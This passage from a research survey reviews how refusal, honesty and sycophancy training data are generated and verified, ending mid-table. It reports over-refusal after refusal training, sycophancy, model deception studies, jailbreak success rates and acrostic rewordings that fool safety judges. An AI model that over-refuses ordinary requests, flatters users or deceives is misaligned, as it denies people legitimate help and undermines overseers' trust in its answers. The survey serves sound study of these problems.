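CircuitSynth needs someone to supply the attributes and rules. Simula, the system in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, has a language model propose them from a short description of the dataset. For a dataset of stories about cats, the attributes might be the type of cat, the format of the story and the intended audience. The model expands each attribute into a taxonomy, a tree of increasingly specific values. At each node, it makes several separate proposals for the next level, then criticises the combined list in a second call and adds, removes or merges entries.

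The model also decides which taxonomies belong together and how to weight each combination, to avoid unsuitable requests such as a horror novel for toddlers. It turns the sampled values into instructions for a writer and checks the results against those instructions. For questions with a right answer, Simula uses separate prompts to check whether the answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, because models tend to agree with whatever a prompt suggests. All these checks rely on a language model's judgment, so Simula, unlike the circuit, provides no proof that invalid plans are impossible.

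A language model's taxonomies are much easier to produce than a hand-written specification, and they may include values that a developer would have forgotten. But the model can also miss a branch, such as big wild cats, and every value below it. Asking for several proposals reduces this risk without removing it.

Coverage figures based on a taxonomy can't reveal a branch missing from it, just as they can't reveal the missing age attribute in the example specification. The only way to find a missing branch is to compare the taxonomy with an independent source. Simula's developers did this with six existing taxonomies, checking which expert entries their system had missed, which of its own entries were irrelevant, and which were relevant but absent from the experts' version.

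## Audits of refusal datasets built by generating and filtering

Developers usually build a refusal dataset by drawing up a taxonomy of harms, having a language model write prompts for each entry and a response to each prompt, and keeping only the examples that pass a verifier. This method uses no solver and no circuit like CircuitSynth's. Some examples that pass the verifier may still break the rules. If every draft for a plan fails, that plan disappears from the dataset, perhaps without any record.

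### What three recent pipelines enforce

The pipeline of Baracaldo and colleagues, part of a toolkit called Granite.Trust, starts from some seed examples and the policy for one risk. A language model writes prompts meant to draw out a violation, and a program removes duplicates. The sample configuration sets the similarity threshold at 1.0, the score of two identical texts, so this step would catch little beyond exact copies. Granite Guardian then filters the prompts, the language model writes refusals, and Granite Guardian filters those too. The process repeats until it has produced the requested number of examples.

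The policy format describes its "cannot contain" lists as hard constraints, but only Granite Guardian enforces them, and the paper gives no error rates for it. The filter also removes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so a developer has to get near-miss examples elsewhere. For some risks, the open models that Baracaldo and colleagues tried rarely wrote a harmful prompt. The dataset can still fill its quota for such a risk, but only with the few kinds of prompt that got through.

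In SpecAlign, a program samples the small specifications, so they are guaranteed to meet Wang and colleagues' requirements for the mix of rules if the rules are tagged correctly. GPT-4o-mini assigned some of the tags. It agreed with human annotators on 97.6% of the tags for whether a rule encourages or forbids something, and on 94.6% of the tags for the rule's subject.

The later steps all depend on models. An attacker model writes requests designed to provoke a violation, a defender model answers, and a judge model decides whether the answer breaks a rule. If it does, the answer becomes the rejected response of a preference pair, and the model being trained writes the preferred response with the rules in its prompt. The published algorithm never checks the preferred response. If five turns produce no violation, it drops the seed prompt, so the dataset leaves out requests that the defender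 handles well. Wang and colleagues chose a defender from the GLM family partly because stronger models such as GPT-5.2 broke the rules too rarely.

One of their own examples suggests the judge can be too strict. The attacker asked how the director of a failing clinic could win over a donor who wanted priority care for one client. The defender recommended treating patients by medical need and discussed the clinic's long-term sustainability. The judge still ruled that the answer lacked "big-picture thinking", so a sensible reply became a rejected response.

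*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) deals with agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools. Its pipeline first draws a source of risk (such as a corrupted tool description), a way of failing (such as running an unsafe command) and a resulting harm (such as a privacy leak), and sets whether the agent will handle the risk safely. A model turns this plan into a full record of the agent's steps. A program then checks the form of every tool call, and another model checks whether the events match the plan.

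The developers generated 32,787 pairs of records and used AgentDoG, a classifier they had trained for the purpose, to check that the safe record in each pair handled the risk. It rejected 12%, leaving 28,705. A small model trained on the filtered records and ordinary tool-use data scored 20.3% for harmful behaviour on the AgentHarm test, compared with 31.9% for a model trained on the unfiltered records. But both models completed only 6.1% of the ordinary tasks in the AgentDyn test, compared with 49.4% before any of this training and 25.0% after training on the tool-use data alone.

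| Pipeline | Fixed by construction | Checked by a program | Judged only by a classifier or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite.Trust | Which policy the writer receives; number of examples | Duplicates | Whether the prompt is harmful and the response obeys the policy |
| SpecAlign | Number and mix of rules in each specification | Similarity of new attacks to stored ones | Whether the rejected response breaks a rule (nothing checks the preferred one) |
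| AgentDoG 1.5 | Risk source, failure, harm and intended outcome in the plan | Form of tool calls | Whether the record matches the plan and handles the risk safely |

### Prompts that vanish

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, counted what such a pipeline discards. They wanted a model that refuses requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion but still answers factual questions about the same events. Their generator divided politics into subtopics and specific points, then wrote requests in the voices of 38 personas, with a target length for each. Qwen3-8B, the model they planned to train, wrote the refusals after being instructed to refuse. The WildGuard classifier checked that each response was a refusal.

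With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.88%) had no accepted refusal. Qwen3-8B either answered these prompts even when told to refuse or gave refusals that WildGuard failed to recognise, so they are unlikely to be a random sample of the set. López-Ávila and colleagues call them the drop set and suggest that they may be the hardest examples. An earlier build of the same data has no file of the dropped prompts.

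The researchers tried two repairs. The first was to repeat the attempt up to four times, with a more forceful instruction in the later rounds, which left only 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. The second was to attach a neutral refusal borrowed from another prompt. Borrowing takes almost no effort, but the response is then unrelated to the request, and Liu and colleagues suspect that stock refusals cause over-refusal.

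Enforcing a rule by rejection can therefore defeat a coverage target. If a group makes up a share s of the drafts and the verifier accepts a fraction a of them, the group's share of the finished set is

s · a / ā,

where ā is the acceptance rate over all drafts. Under uniform draws from the example specification, harmful requests framed as fiction make up a sixth of the plans. If the verifier accepts 40% of those drafts and 90% of all others, their share falls to 8.2%. To keep the planned shares, a pipeline needs a quota for each group, repeated attempts until the quota is full, and a list of the plans that stay empty.

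The best evidence that the lost examples matter comes from *GR-SAP*, which mixes safety examples into fine-tuning for unrelated tasks to keep the model safe. When a guard model rejected a response, the pipeline either dropped the example or replaced the response with a safe one. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 4.99% of test prompts with dropping and 0.58% with replacement. For OLMo 2, which was much safer to begin with, the figures were 0.55% and 0.50%. Part of the gain on Llama 3 may come from oversampling hard cases, which were usually less than 10% of the generated data but made up half of the safety examples when there were enough of them. The tests didn't measure over-refusal, which could easily have risen.

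### Training on the completed set

López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the refusals completed by repeated attempts, without any examples of harmless requests. After four passes through the data, it refused 84.75% of the political prompts it was supposed to refuse, up from 9.47%. Across three general tests of harmful requests (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak), its average rate of unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But its refusal rate on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which resemble harmful ones, rose from 2% to 74%.

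All these figures compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they measure the effect of training only on refusals, not whether recovering the 8,009 prompts helped. López-Ávila and colleagues say they are not ranking single attempts against repeated ones. WildGuard both filtered the training data and scored the refusals. If it misclassifies some kind of evasive answer as a refusal, the model would learn to give that kind of answer and the test would count it as a refusal.

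Adding harmless requests with helpful answers reduces over-refusal, and which model wrote the answers seems to matter. The researchers added about 5,000 prompts from the SafeChain dataset, once with the original answers from a stronger model and once with answers that Qwen3-8B wrote and WildGuard verified. The model's own answers cut over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% when the refusals came from single attempts, and from 25.2% to 4.4% when borrowed refusals filled the gaps.

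This comparison changed both the source of the answers and the checking. The two versions also differ in a few prompts, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated a cause. In a separate comparison on other data, Qwen3-8B wrote the answers both times, and adding the check made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the source of the answers matters more than the check.

Adding answers to harmless requests removed most of the over-refusal, but it also removed most of the general safety gain, a loss the headline figures don't show. After 12 passes, the model trained on single-attempt refusals and its own verified answers refused only 3.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, but 20.6% of its responses on the three general tests were unsafe, compared with 26.3% for the untrained model. The model trained on the completed refusals alone refused 70.0% of the safe prompts, and 0.2% of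 its responses on the general tests were unsafe. These figures are averages over two training runs. The model trained with answers kept much more of its refusal behavior on the targeted political prompts, refusing 76.0% of them.

### Near-miss pairs

To teach the boundary more directly, López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of prompts on the same subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the other is a request for an argument that its enforcement of the policy was malicious. Many people would call the second prompt ordinary political opinion. The researchers describe the boundary as a choice for each deployment, not an objective truth.

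They added 4,986 of the harmless prompts, with the model's own answers, to the single-attempt refusals. On 1,539 pairs from a separate prompt source, the refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% for harmless prompts and from 91.88% to 87.72% for harmful ones. That is about 443 fewer wrong refusals and 64 fewer correct ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to help with manipulation than to refuse a factual question.

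A version with verified answers had a similar effect on two models after 12 passes. It cut wrong refusals from 53.0% to 4.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 82.0% to 28.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and it reduced correct refusals by 3 to 4 percentage points. Over-refusal on XSTest barely changed in either model. Near-miss pairs therefore seem to correct behaviour close to the subjects they cover and to do little elsewhere. The evidence covers only political persuasion, and the researchers had not finished checking for near-duplicates between the training and test prompts.

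They also wrote 12,175 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as questions about liquidating assets. WildGuard rejected 157 as harmful. It rejected about 6% of the prompts about statistics or written as satire or journalism, but only 0.8% of those built on words with two meanings. Nobody checked which rejections were mistakes. Adding the surviving prompts to the training data sharply reduced over-refusal. The paper's main text reports that harmful responses decreased, but a figure caption reports that they increased. An increase is more plausible, because training on refusals alone had already brought the rate close to zero.

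### What a verifier guarantees

Suppose a language model writes 10,000 drafts and 5% of them break a rule. The verifier misses 10% of the bad drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, so it accepts 50 of the 500 bad drafts and 9,025 of the 9,500 good ones. Of the 9,075 accepted drafts, 0.55% are bad. The verifier also rejects 475 good drafts and only 450 bad ones, so more than half of the drafts it rejects are good.

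In general, if a fraction b of drafts is bad, the verifier misses a fraction m of those and wrongly rejects a fraction f of the good ones, then the bad share of the accepted set is

b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

This share depends heavily on how often the writer fails. If 80% of the drafts for a plan are bad, perhaps because the model keeps answering a request it should refuse, then with the same verifier 8% of all drafts are bad and accepted, and 19% are good and accepted. This means 30% of the accepted examples for that plan are bad. Repeated attempts fill the gap in coverage but do not change this percentage, so the examples they add are the least reliable in the set. A more forceful instruction can help by lowering b. Human reviewers should probably spend most of their time on plans that needed many attempts.

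A second verifier with the same error rates would cut the 50 bad drafts to 5 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both verifiers miss the same 10% of bad drafts, the second removes none of the 50 and only rejects more good drafts.

### What an audit can add

People can check a random sample of the finished set. If the true rate of bad examples is p, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance equals 5%:

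(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. To show that fewer than one example in 1,000 is bad, auditors would have to check about 3,000 and find no bad ones. Smaller audits easily miss rare faults. At the 0.55% rate above, a sample of 300 has a 19% chance of containing no bad examples.

The upper limit on the error rate applies to the whole set, not to each topic. If 300 checks are spread evenly over eight topics, each topic gets about 37, and a clean result only puts an upper limit of about 8% on that topic's error rate. Auditors also need a separate sample of discarded drafts, because a sample of accepted drafts gives no information about the discarded ones.

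The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every bad example they check. If they recognise only a fraction d, a clean audit limits d·p instead of p, and the upper limit becomes 3/(n·d). With 300 checks and d = 0.2, the limit is 5% instead of 1%. If no auditor can recognise a certain kind of fault, d is zero for that kind and the audit gives no limit on it. A low d is a realistic worry because the remaining bad examples all got past the verifier and may be unusually hard to spot.

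Two doctoral students and GPT-5.2 rated a sample of SpecAlign's pairs on whether the preferred response obeyed the rules and the rejected one broke them. All three agreed on 93.7% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as separate from the judges used to make the data, but their cost breakdown lists it as the safety judge, so its agreement is weak evidence. Two people is also a small panel, and the rate at which raters agree can differ from the share of labels that are correct.

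### How reliable the judges are

The error rates in the worked example are optimistic for difficult material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from attacks on four open models and compared them with the verdicts of four published safety judges. The judges were often close to chance. This is not a general accuracy figure, because another automatic judge had already flagged every response as harmful before people labelled it. The human labellers rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.)

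In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses, again with extra weight on cases where automatic judges disagreed. They found 108 ambiguous or only partly harmful. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (about 78%) and the classifier Llama Guard 102 times (about 77%). A yes-or-no verifier must also label the ambiguous cases, and a safety dataset may contain many such cases if partial help is one of its response types.

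Some studies are more favourable to model judges. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two model judges with three people on 80 examples. For final responses, the judges' scores correlated with the people's at 0.82, compared with 0.78 among the people themselves. This suggests that a good judge can sometimes replace an additional human rater, although 80 examples are too few to reveal rare faults.

Combining several judges is a common remedy, but it works only if each judge is accurate and they make different mistakes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three open models to judge about 280,000 responses from fifteen benchmarks, some of which tested knowledge instead of safety. All three gave the same label only about 22% of the time, while three coin tosses would agree 25% of the time. A majority vote among such judges offers little assurance that the labels are correct, though two of the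 three were small models and stronger ones would probably do better.

Judges can also fail on the same cases. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese prompts and responses, including prompts reworded in 21 ways to hide their intent. No judge both detected unsafe responses best and raised the fewest false alarms on safe ones. Two of the rewordings, both based on acrostics, lowered detection in all seven judges. A dataset filtered by all seven would therefore contain more faults of this kind than their average error rates suggest.

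The direction of the errors also varies. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, one of them by as much as twenty to one. Another judge's built-in safety filter often refused to judge the violating cases, which would create a drop set inside the verifier. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found errors mostly in the other direction. The paper's judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses (4.5%) and missed 4 of 83 unsafe ones when an assistant answered without stored memories of earlier tasks. When the assistant used its memories, the judge wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe responses (16.5%) and missed 2 of 177 unsafe ones.

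A developer therefore can't assume that a verifier's error rates on a benchmark will hold on a new dataset. AgentDoG's precision and recall on its developers' benchmark of 1,000 agent records imply that the released versions miss between 19% and 34% of unsafe records and reject between 19% and 48% of safe ones. At those rates, every version would have rejected at least 19% of the 32,787 training records even if all of them had been sound. The filter rejected 12%, so it must have behaved differently on the training records. Finding out how many bad records it let through would require a labelled sample of them.

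## Honesty data, where the right answer depends on what the model knows

Whether a refusal is correct depends only on the request and the policy, but whether "I don't know" is correct also depends on what the model knows. If a user asks when a small town opened its first library, "I don't know" is honest from a model that doesn't know the date and false from one that does. A developer therefore can't safely reuse the same honesty data for every model.

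A plan could record whether the model knows the answer, but someone would have to test the model to find out, and retest it whenever it changed.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It counts a statement as honest if it matches the model's own belief, and a belief as accurate if it is true. In its tests, larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

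### Known claims in a fixed template

One way to get correct labels is to start with claims whose truth is already known. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, did this to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes:

1. Take a labelled text from one of 17 public datasets, such as "this movie is great", labelled as positive sentiment.
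2. Turn it into a true claim (the text "is positive sentiment") or a false one (it "is not positive sentiment").
3. Insert the claim into a fixed template, in which a professor with a random name, age and university agrees or disagrees with it at random and asks for the model's view.
4. Make the target response "agree" for true claims and "disagree" for false ones, whatever the professor thinks.
5. Ask the model about each claim without the professor's opinion, and remove the claims it gets wrong.

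The random choice in step 3 guarantees that the user's opinion doesn't help predict the right answer. The answers are as reliable as the labels in the original datasets. Step 5 filters the data according to what the model knows. Wei and colleagues reasoned that a model can't learn to put the truth above the user's opinion if it doesn't know the truth, and may learn to answer at random instead. On a test of false sums, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's Flan-PaLM was almost perfect when trained with this filter and erratic without it.

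The filter is weak because it tests the model only once on each claim, and there are only two possible answers. If a model knows 60% of the claims and guesses the rest, the filter keeps the 60% and about half of the other 40%, so about a quarter of the claims it keeps are lucky guesses. Wei and colleagues suspect that guessing explains why the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every false sum after training.

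Another possible explanation is the template, which forms every false claim by putting "not" before the correct label. For 10 of the 17 datasets, a model could get every answer right just by checking for "not". The false sums, such as "1 + 1 = 956446", don't contain the word, so a model using this shortcut would agree with all of them. Wei and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. The larger models rejected the sums, so they can't have relied on the shortcut alone. A developer could remove the shortcut by treating truth and wording as separate attributes and covering all four combinations, for instance by also writing false claims with a wrong label and no "not".

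After training, models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no right answer, such as political ones. The larger models also almost stopped agreeing with false sums. But every sum in that test was false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored perfectly.

The fixed template generalised only partly. Varying the name, age, pair of universities, opinion and order of answers gives 244 million versions of a single claim, but they all share the same sentences. The models improved most on the two tests whose layout was closest to the template, and less on philosophy and politics questions with a different layout. Wei and colleagues had no other formats to test. Training for more than about 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again.

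### Measuring what the model knows

To teach a model to admit ignorance, developers usually ask it each question and change the target response to "I don't know" when its answer is wrong. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers to each open-ended question and calculates the share that are correct.

This only estimates how often the model gives the expected answer to one wording of the question. With a cut-off at half, a question the model gets right 40% of the time has a 37% chance of counting as known. The program that compares answers may also reject a correct answer because it is worded differently.

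Zhu and colleagues also found that very similar questions often get opposite labels, which can teach the model to refuse both, and that labels can go stale during training. To measure how often labels go stale, they briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered well, then retested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score rose on 3,571 (69%) of the 5,175 questions where it had scored below 0.5. On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, the share was only 12% to 23%. These figures overstate how many labels went stale, because they include any rise in the score, even if the model still usually gets the question wrong.

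Their method, CRaFT, discards low-scoring questions on which the model improves during this trial run. It then labels as unknown the remaining questions on which the model's answers are least certain. The table, calculated from their results for Llama-3-8B, shows the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly.

| Test | Before training | Told to admit ignorance, no training | Standard labels | CRaFT |
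|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (similar to training data) | 67% | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| ARC (other multiple-choice questions) | 81% | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| TriviaQA (similar to training data) | 67% | 72% | 77% | 80% |
| Natural Questions (other open questions) | 40% | 45% | 40% | 41% |

On Natural Questions, the model trained with CRaFT refused more than half the questions, but the answers it gave were hardly more accurate than before. It had learned to refuse, but not to identify the questions it would get wrong. Prompting the model to admit ignorance, without this training, worked better. The training did transfer for the older Llama-2-7B, whose accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 29% to 41%.

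*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reports that this kind of training can leave a model either too cautious or still prone to making things up. It proposes basing the labels on the model's internal beliefs instead of on whether its answers are correct.

### The model's own answer as the label

Consistency training doesn't need an answer key. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, with a wrapped version in which the user favours a wrong answer. The model's answer to the clean prompt becomes the target response for the wrapped one.

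Consistency training guarantees that the target is what this model said without pressure, just before training. That answer may still be wrong, so the training can teach the model to stick to a mistake. Wei and colleagues instead remove claims that the model gets wrong. Consistency training also requires someone to decide what the model should ignore, such as a user's opinion about a sum, and what it should take into account, such as a user's allergy when it suggests a recipe.

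The method is meant to prevent two kinds of staleness: responses that reflect a policy the developer has since changed, and responses that come from an older, less capable model. To test the effect of old responses, Irpan and colleagues also trained models on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Model | Target responses | Resisted the user's wrong answer | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No training | 86.0% | 90.3% |
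| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-3.5-Turbo's | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Its own | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No training | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | GPT-3.5-Turbo's | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Its own | 79.5% | 82.3% |

The loss on MMLU was 24 points, but Gemma 3 27B lost less than two points with the same old responses. GPT-3.5-Turbo also comes from a different developer and has its own style, so its age may not be the only cause of the larger loss.

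Irpan and colleagues ran a fairer test of whether the age of responses matters, using old responses from the previous generation of the same model family. They tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, and the results were mixed. Jailbreaks from the ClearHarm test succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.8% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on old responses and 2.9% after training on its own responses. But the model trained on old responses answered 87.5% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 73.1% for the model trained on its own. For the small Gemma 3 4B, training on old responses was much better at stopping jailbreaks. Old responses also led to slightly lower MMLU scores in all three models tested, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Replacing old responses therefore seems most important when they come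 from a much weaker model.

Irpan and colleagues also fitted their jailbreak data to the model by keeping only requests that it refused in plain form but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, which left 830 to 1,330 examples. This makes sense because training changes a model little if it already gives the target response with high probability. For honesty data, the equivalent is to choose prompts on which the model being trained would otherwise be dishonest.

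### Questions that nobody can answer

A developer can avoid measuring the model's knowledge by writing questions that no model could answer, for example about an invented person. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a benchmark with six kinds of unanswerable question:

- The question leaves out information needed to answer it.
- It has several possible meanings.
- It rests on a false premise.
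- It has no objectively right answer.
- Nobody knows the answer yet.
- The answer has changed since the model's training.

For the first four kinds, the label is correct for every model as long as the question has the stated fault. Labels for the other two can become wrong over time, because someone may solve an open problem or a newer model may have been trained on the changed answer.

This method covers only things that no model knows. It doesn't teach a model to tell whether it knows an obscure fact that other models know. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* notes that the benchmark doesn't separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones that are beyond the model, such as very hard mathematics problems. An invented name may also turn out to be real, or the model may simply learn to refuse questions with odd names. More encouragingly, *PhantomBench* (2026) found that a model's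 behaviour on non-existent concepts reliably indicates how it handles rare real ones. This supports using invented concepts in tests, but doesn't show that training on them improves answers about rare real ones.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of four closely matched prompts. In one prompt, the user asks for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist. In another, the target is real but private, so the model should refuse for safety reasons. The other two prompts are controls that replace these targets with ones that allow a normal answer.

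After automatic checks, 269 groups remained. Son and colleagues tested them on six models and kept the 213 in which every model refused and answered as intended. The other 21% failed on at least one model, even though they were designed to have clear right responses. Dropping them is reasonable for a study of how models represent refusals, but it would remove some of the most useful examples from a training set.

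### How knowledge refusals affect safety refusals

Son and colleagues also trained three models to make both kinds of refusal. They used CRaFT for knowledge refusals and, for safety refusals, the FalseReject dataset, which also aims to reduce over-refusal. The table gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model refused.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
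| None | 26.4% | 35.3% | 82.8% |
| Knowledge only | 59.6% | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Safety only | 12.4% | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8% | 65.8% | 84.2% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2% | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| Both mixed together | 16.0% | 22.4% | 35.8% |

Ending with knowledge training caused far more over-refusal than ending with safety training. The difference may come from the datasets' contents rather than from the two kinds of refusal. In Zhu and colleagues' original experiments, CRaFT used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer, which could easily teach a general habit of refusing. FalseReject counteracts that habit, probably most strongly when it comes last.

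Models trained on safety first over-refused more than those trained on knowledge first, but they also refused more harmful requests. On AdvBench, a test made up of harmful requests, they refused 92% to 95%, compared with 64% to 73% for models trained on knowledge first. Mixing the two kinds of data kept over-refusal fairly low, but the models answered only 38% to 43% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 45% to 67% when knowledge training came first.

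One kind of refusal may affect the other because both shift the models' internal activity in similar directions. Son and colleagues calculated each shift relative to the matched control prompts and found a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the two were closest (1 would mean identical directions). A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from this activity was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. One trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. A developer should therefore probably set one target for the share of refusals across honesty and safety data combined.

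### Does honesty training transfer?

The evidence on training models to admit ignorance is mixed. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that models trained to abstain on questions about time rarely did so appropriately on other subjects. *Abstain-R1* (2026) had more success using reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Its 3-billion-parameter model abstained more often in several domains, including questions about obscure facts.

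There is better evidence that training against lying can transfer. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Anthropic reported that training models to admit deception raised their average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings unlike the training data. Three of these settings used models that researchers had trained to lie, which makes the result harder to interpret, because a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of such models and found only limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

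In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using Chinese models that give false answers about politically sensitive subjects but sometimes answer the same questions correctly. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on honesty data about unrelated subjects. In some examples, the model responded honestly despite a system prompt that encouraged deception. In others, it admitted that its previous response had deceived the user. Fine-tuning on this data was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers to 90 questions on 12 censored topics, but no method removed every falsehood.

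Some of the gain on such a test could come from fine-tuning of any kind. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on its own arguments about whether a blog's author was male or female, then tested it on Casademunt and colleagues' questions. Training on either correct or wrong conclusions reduced the share of answers that followed the Chinese government's framing by about 14 percentage points. But honest examples can help without fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues got more truthful answers by putting 16 of the model's own correct answers to other questions in its prompt.

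Africa and Pfau got a different result when they used only persuasive wrong conclusions and checked the model's internal activity for signs that it knew they were wrong. This was the only training that increased the government's framing, though the effect was weak and the set had only 34 examples. Whether a false statement teaches dishonesty may therefore depend on whether the model knows it is false.

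Other bad data can also reduce honesty. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that making misaligned examples 2% of the training data raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of deception from 18.9% to 22.8%. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear increase until misaligned examples made up about 30%. The harm from a small share of bad honesty labels may therefore depend on the model.

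## Training experiments that vary the diversity of prompts

The direct way to test whether varied prompts make a model safer is to train two models on the same number of examples, with one set more varied than the other, and compare how the models behave. Few published experiments do exactly this. Most also change something else, such as the quality of the examples or how closely they resemble the test, and some of the most careful ones train classifiers instead of models that write responses.

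### An unseen word for a known task

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used an artificial language to control exactly what the safety data left out. Each input consists of two task symbols and 15 to 25 text symbols generated by a probabilistic grammar. Each task symbol stands for a fixed substitution that replaces every text symbol with another. The correct output is the text after both substitutions.

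Whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination of task and text, as it does in English, where a request to design a bomb is unsafe but a request to design a bicycle or give the history of bombs is not. The grammar produces two groups of texts. Of the ten task symbols in the safety training, eight are safe with texts from one group and only two are safe with texts from the other. The models learned to carry out safe requests and to answer unsafe ones with a string of null symbols, which represents a refusal in this toy setting.

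Two more task symbols never appear in the safety training. Each stands for the same substitution as one of the other ten, so it is a synonym, and the models had learned it earlier along with the rest of the language. The table shows how accurately the models carried out unsafe requests after safety training, with familiar task symbols and with one unseen synonym. ("Unlearning" here means a method that makes the refusal more probable and the unsafe output less probable.)

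| Training method | Familiar symbols | One unseen synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.6% | 100% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 11.8% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 98.5% |

The safety training had almost no effect on requests with a synonym. The 51.6% figure is odd because the same model produced null symbols 99.8% of the time on the same kind of request, so the two figures can't describe the same outputs. Perhaps the accuracy test gives the model the correct earlier symbols before each prediction, which would prompt it to continue. Whatever the reason, the synonym accounts for only about half of the 100% in that row.

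The toy setup is useful because we know the model learned the synonym's meaning just as well as the original symbol's, so its failure to refuse must come from the gap in the safety data. With a released chatbot, outsiders can rarely tell whether such a failure comes from a gap in the safety data or from a gap in what the model learned.

Jain and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. The weight changes from safety training mostly affected unsafe inputs, making the internal activity they produced less like that of safe inputs. Requests with an unseen synonym produced activity much like that of safe requests, so the changes hardly affected them. The chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B also separate safe prompts from unsafe ones internally. This supports the explanation but doesn't test the effect of missing wordings, because outsiders don't know which wordings Meta's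 safety data contained.

The toy experiment probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary paraphrases. Its symbols are arbitrary, while two English phrasings of a request usually share words and appear in similar contexts. The models also had only about three million parameters. More importantly, the experiment removes a wording but never adds variety, for example by training a model on five synonyms for each task and testing it on a sixth. The result shows that a gap in wording can defeat safety training, but not that more variety would protect against unforeseen gaps.

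### Questions and instructions

Bianchi and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in English. They wrote each harmful request as both a question and an instruction. For example, they rewrote "How do I break into a house?" as an instruction to write a step-by-step guide. They then trained models on the questions, on the instructions, or on half of each. Models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the others did.

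This is a clean comparison because the topics, responses and number of examples were the same. But most of the test prompts were instructions, so the result may mean only that training prompts should look like test prompts. The mixed set did about as well as the set made up entirely of instructions, which suggests that a form of prompt doesn't have to make up most of the training data for a model to learn it.

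A few hundred safety examples made these models much safer, but that is too few to include even half of the 1,056 plans in the example specification, so a developer has to choose which plans to use.

### Balancing the harm categories

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested two ways of choosing safety examples. They drew 50 to 1,000 examples from the 2,483 that Bianchi and colleagues had published, added them to 20,000 ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the combined data. They picked the examples either at random or in equal numbers from each category of harm, using category labels from a language model. A scoring model rated the responses to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Without any safety examples, the score was 2.37.

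| Safety examples | Random | Balanced by category |
|---|---|---|
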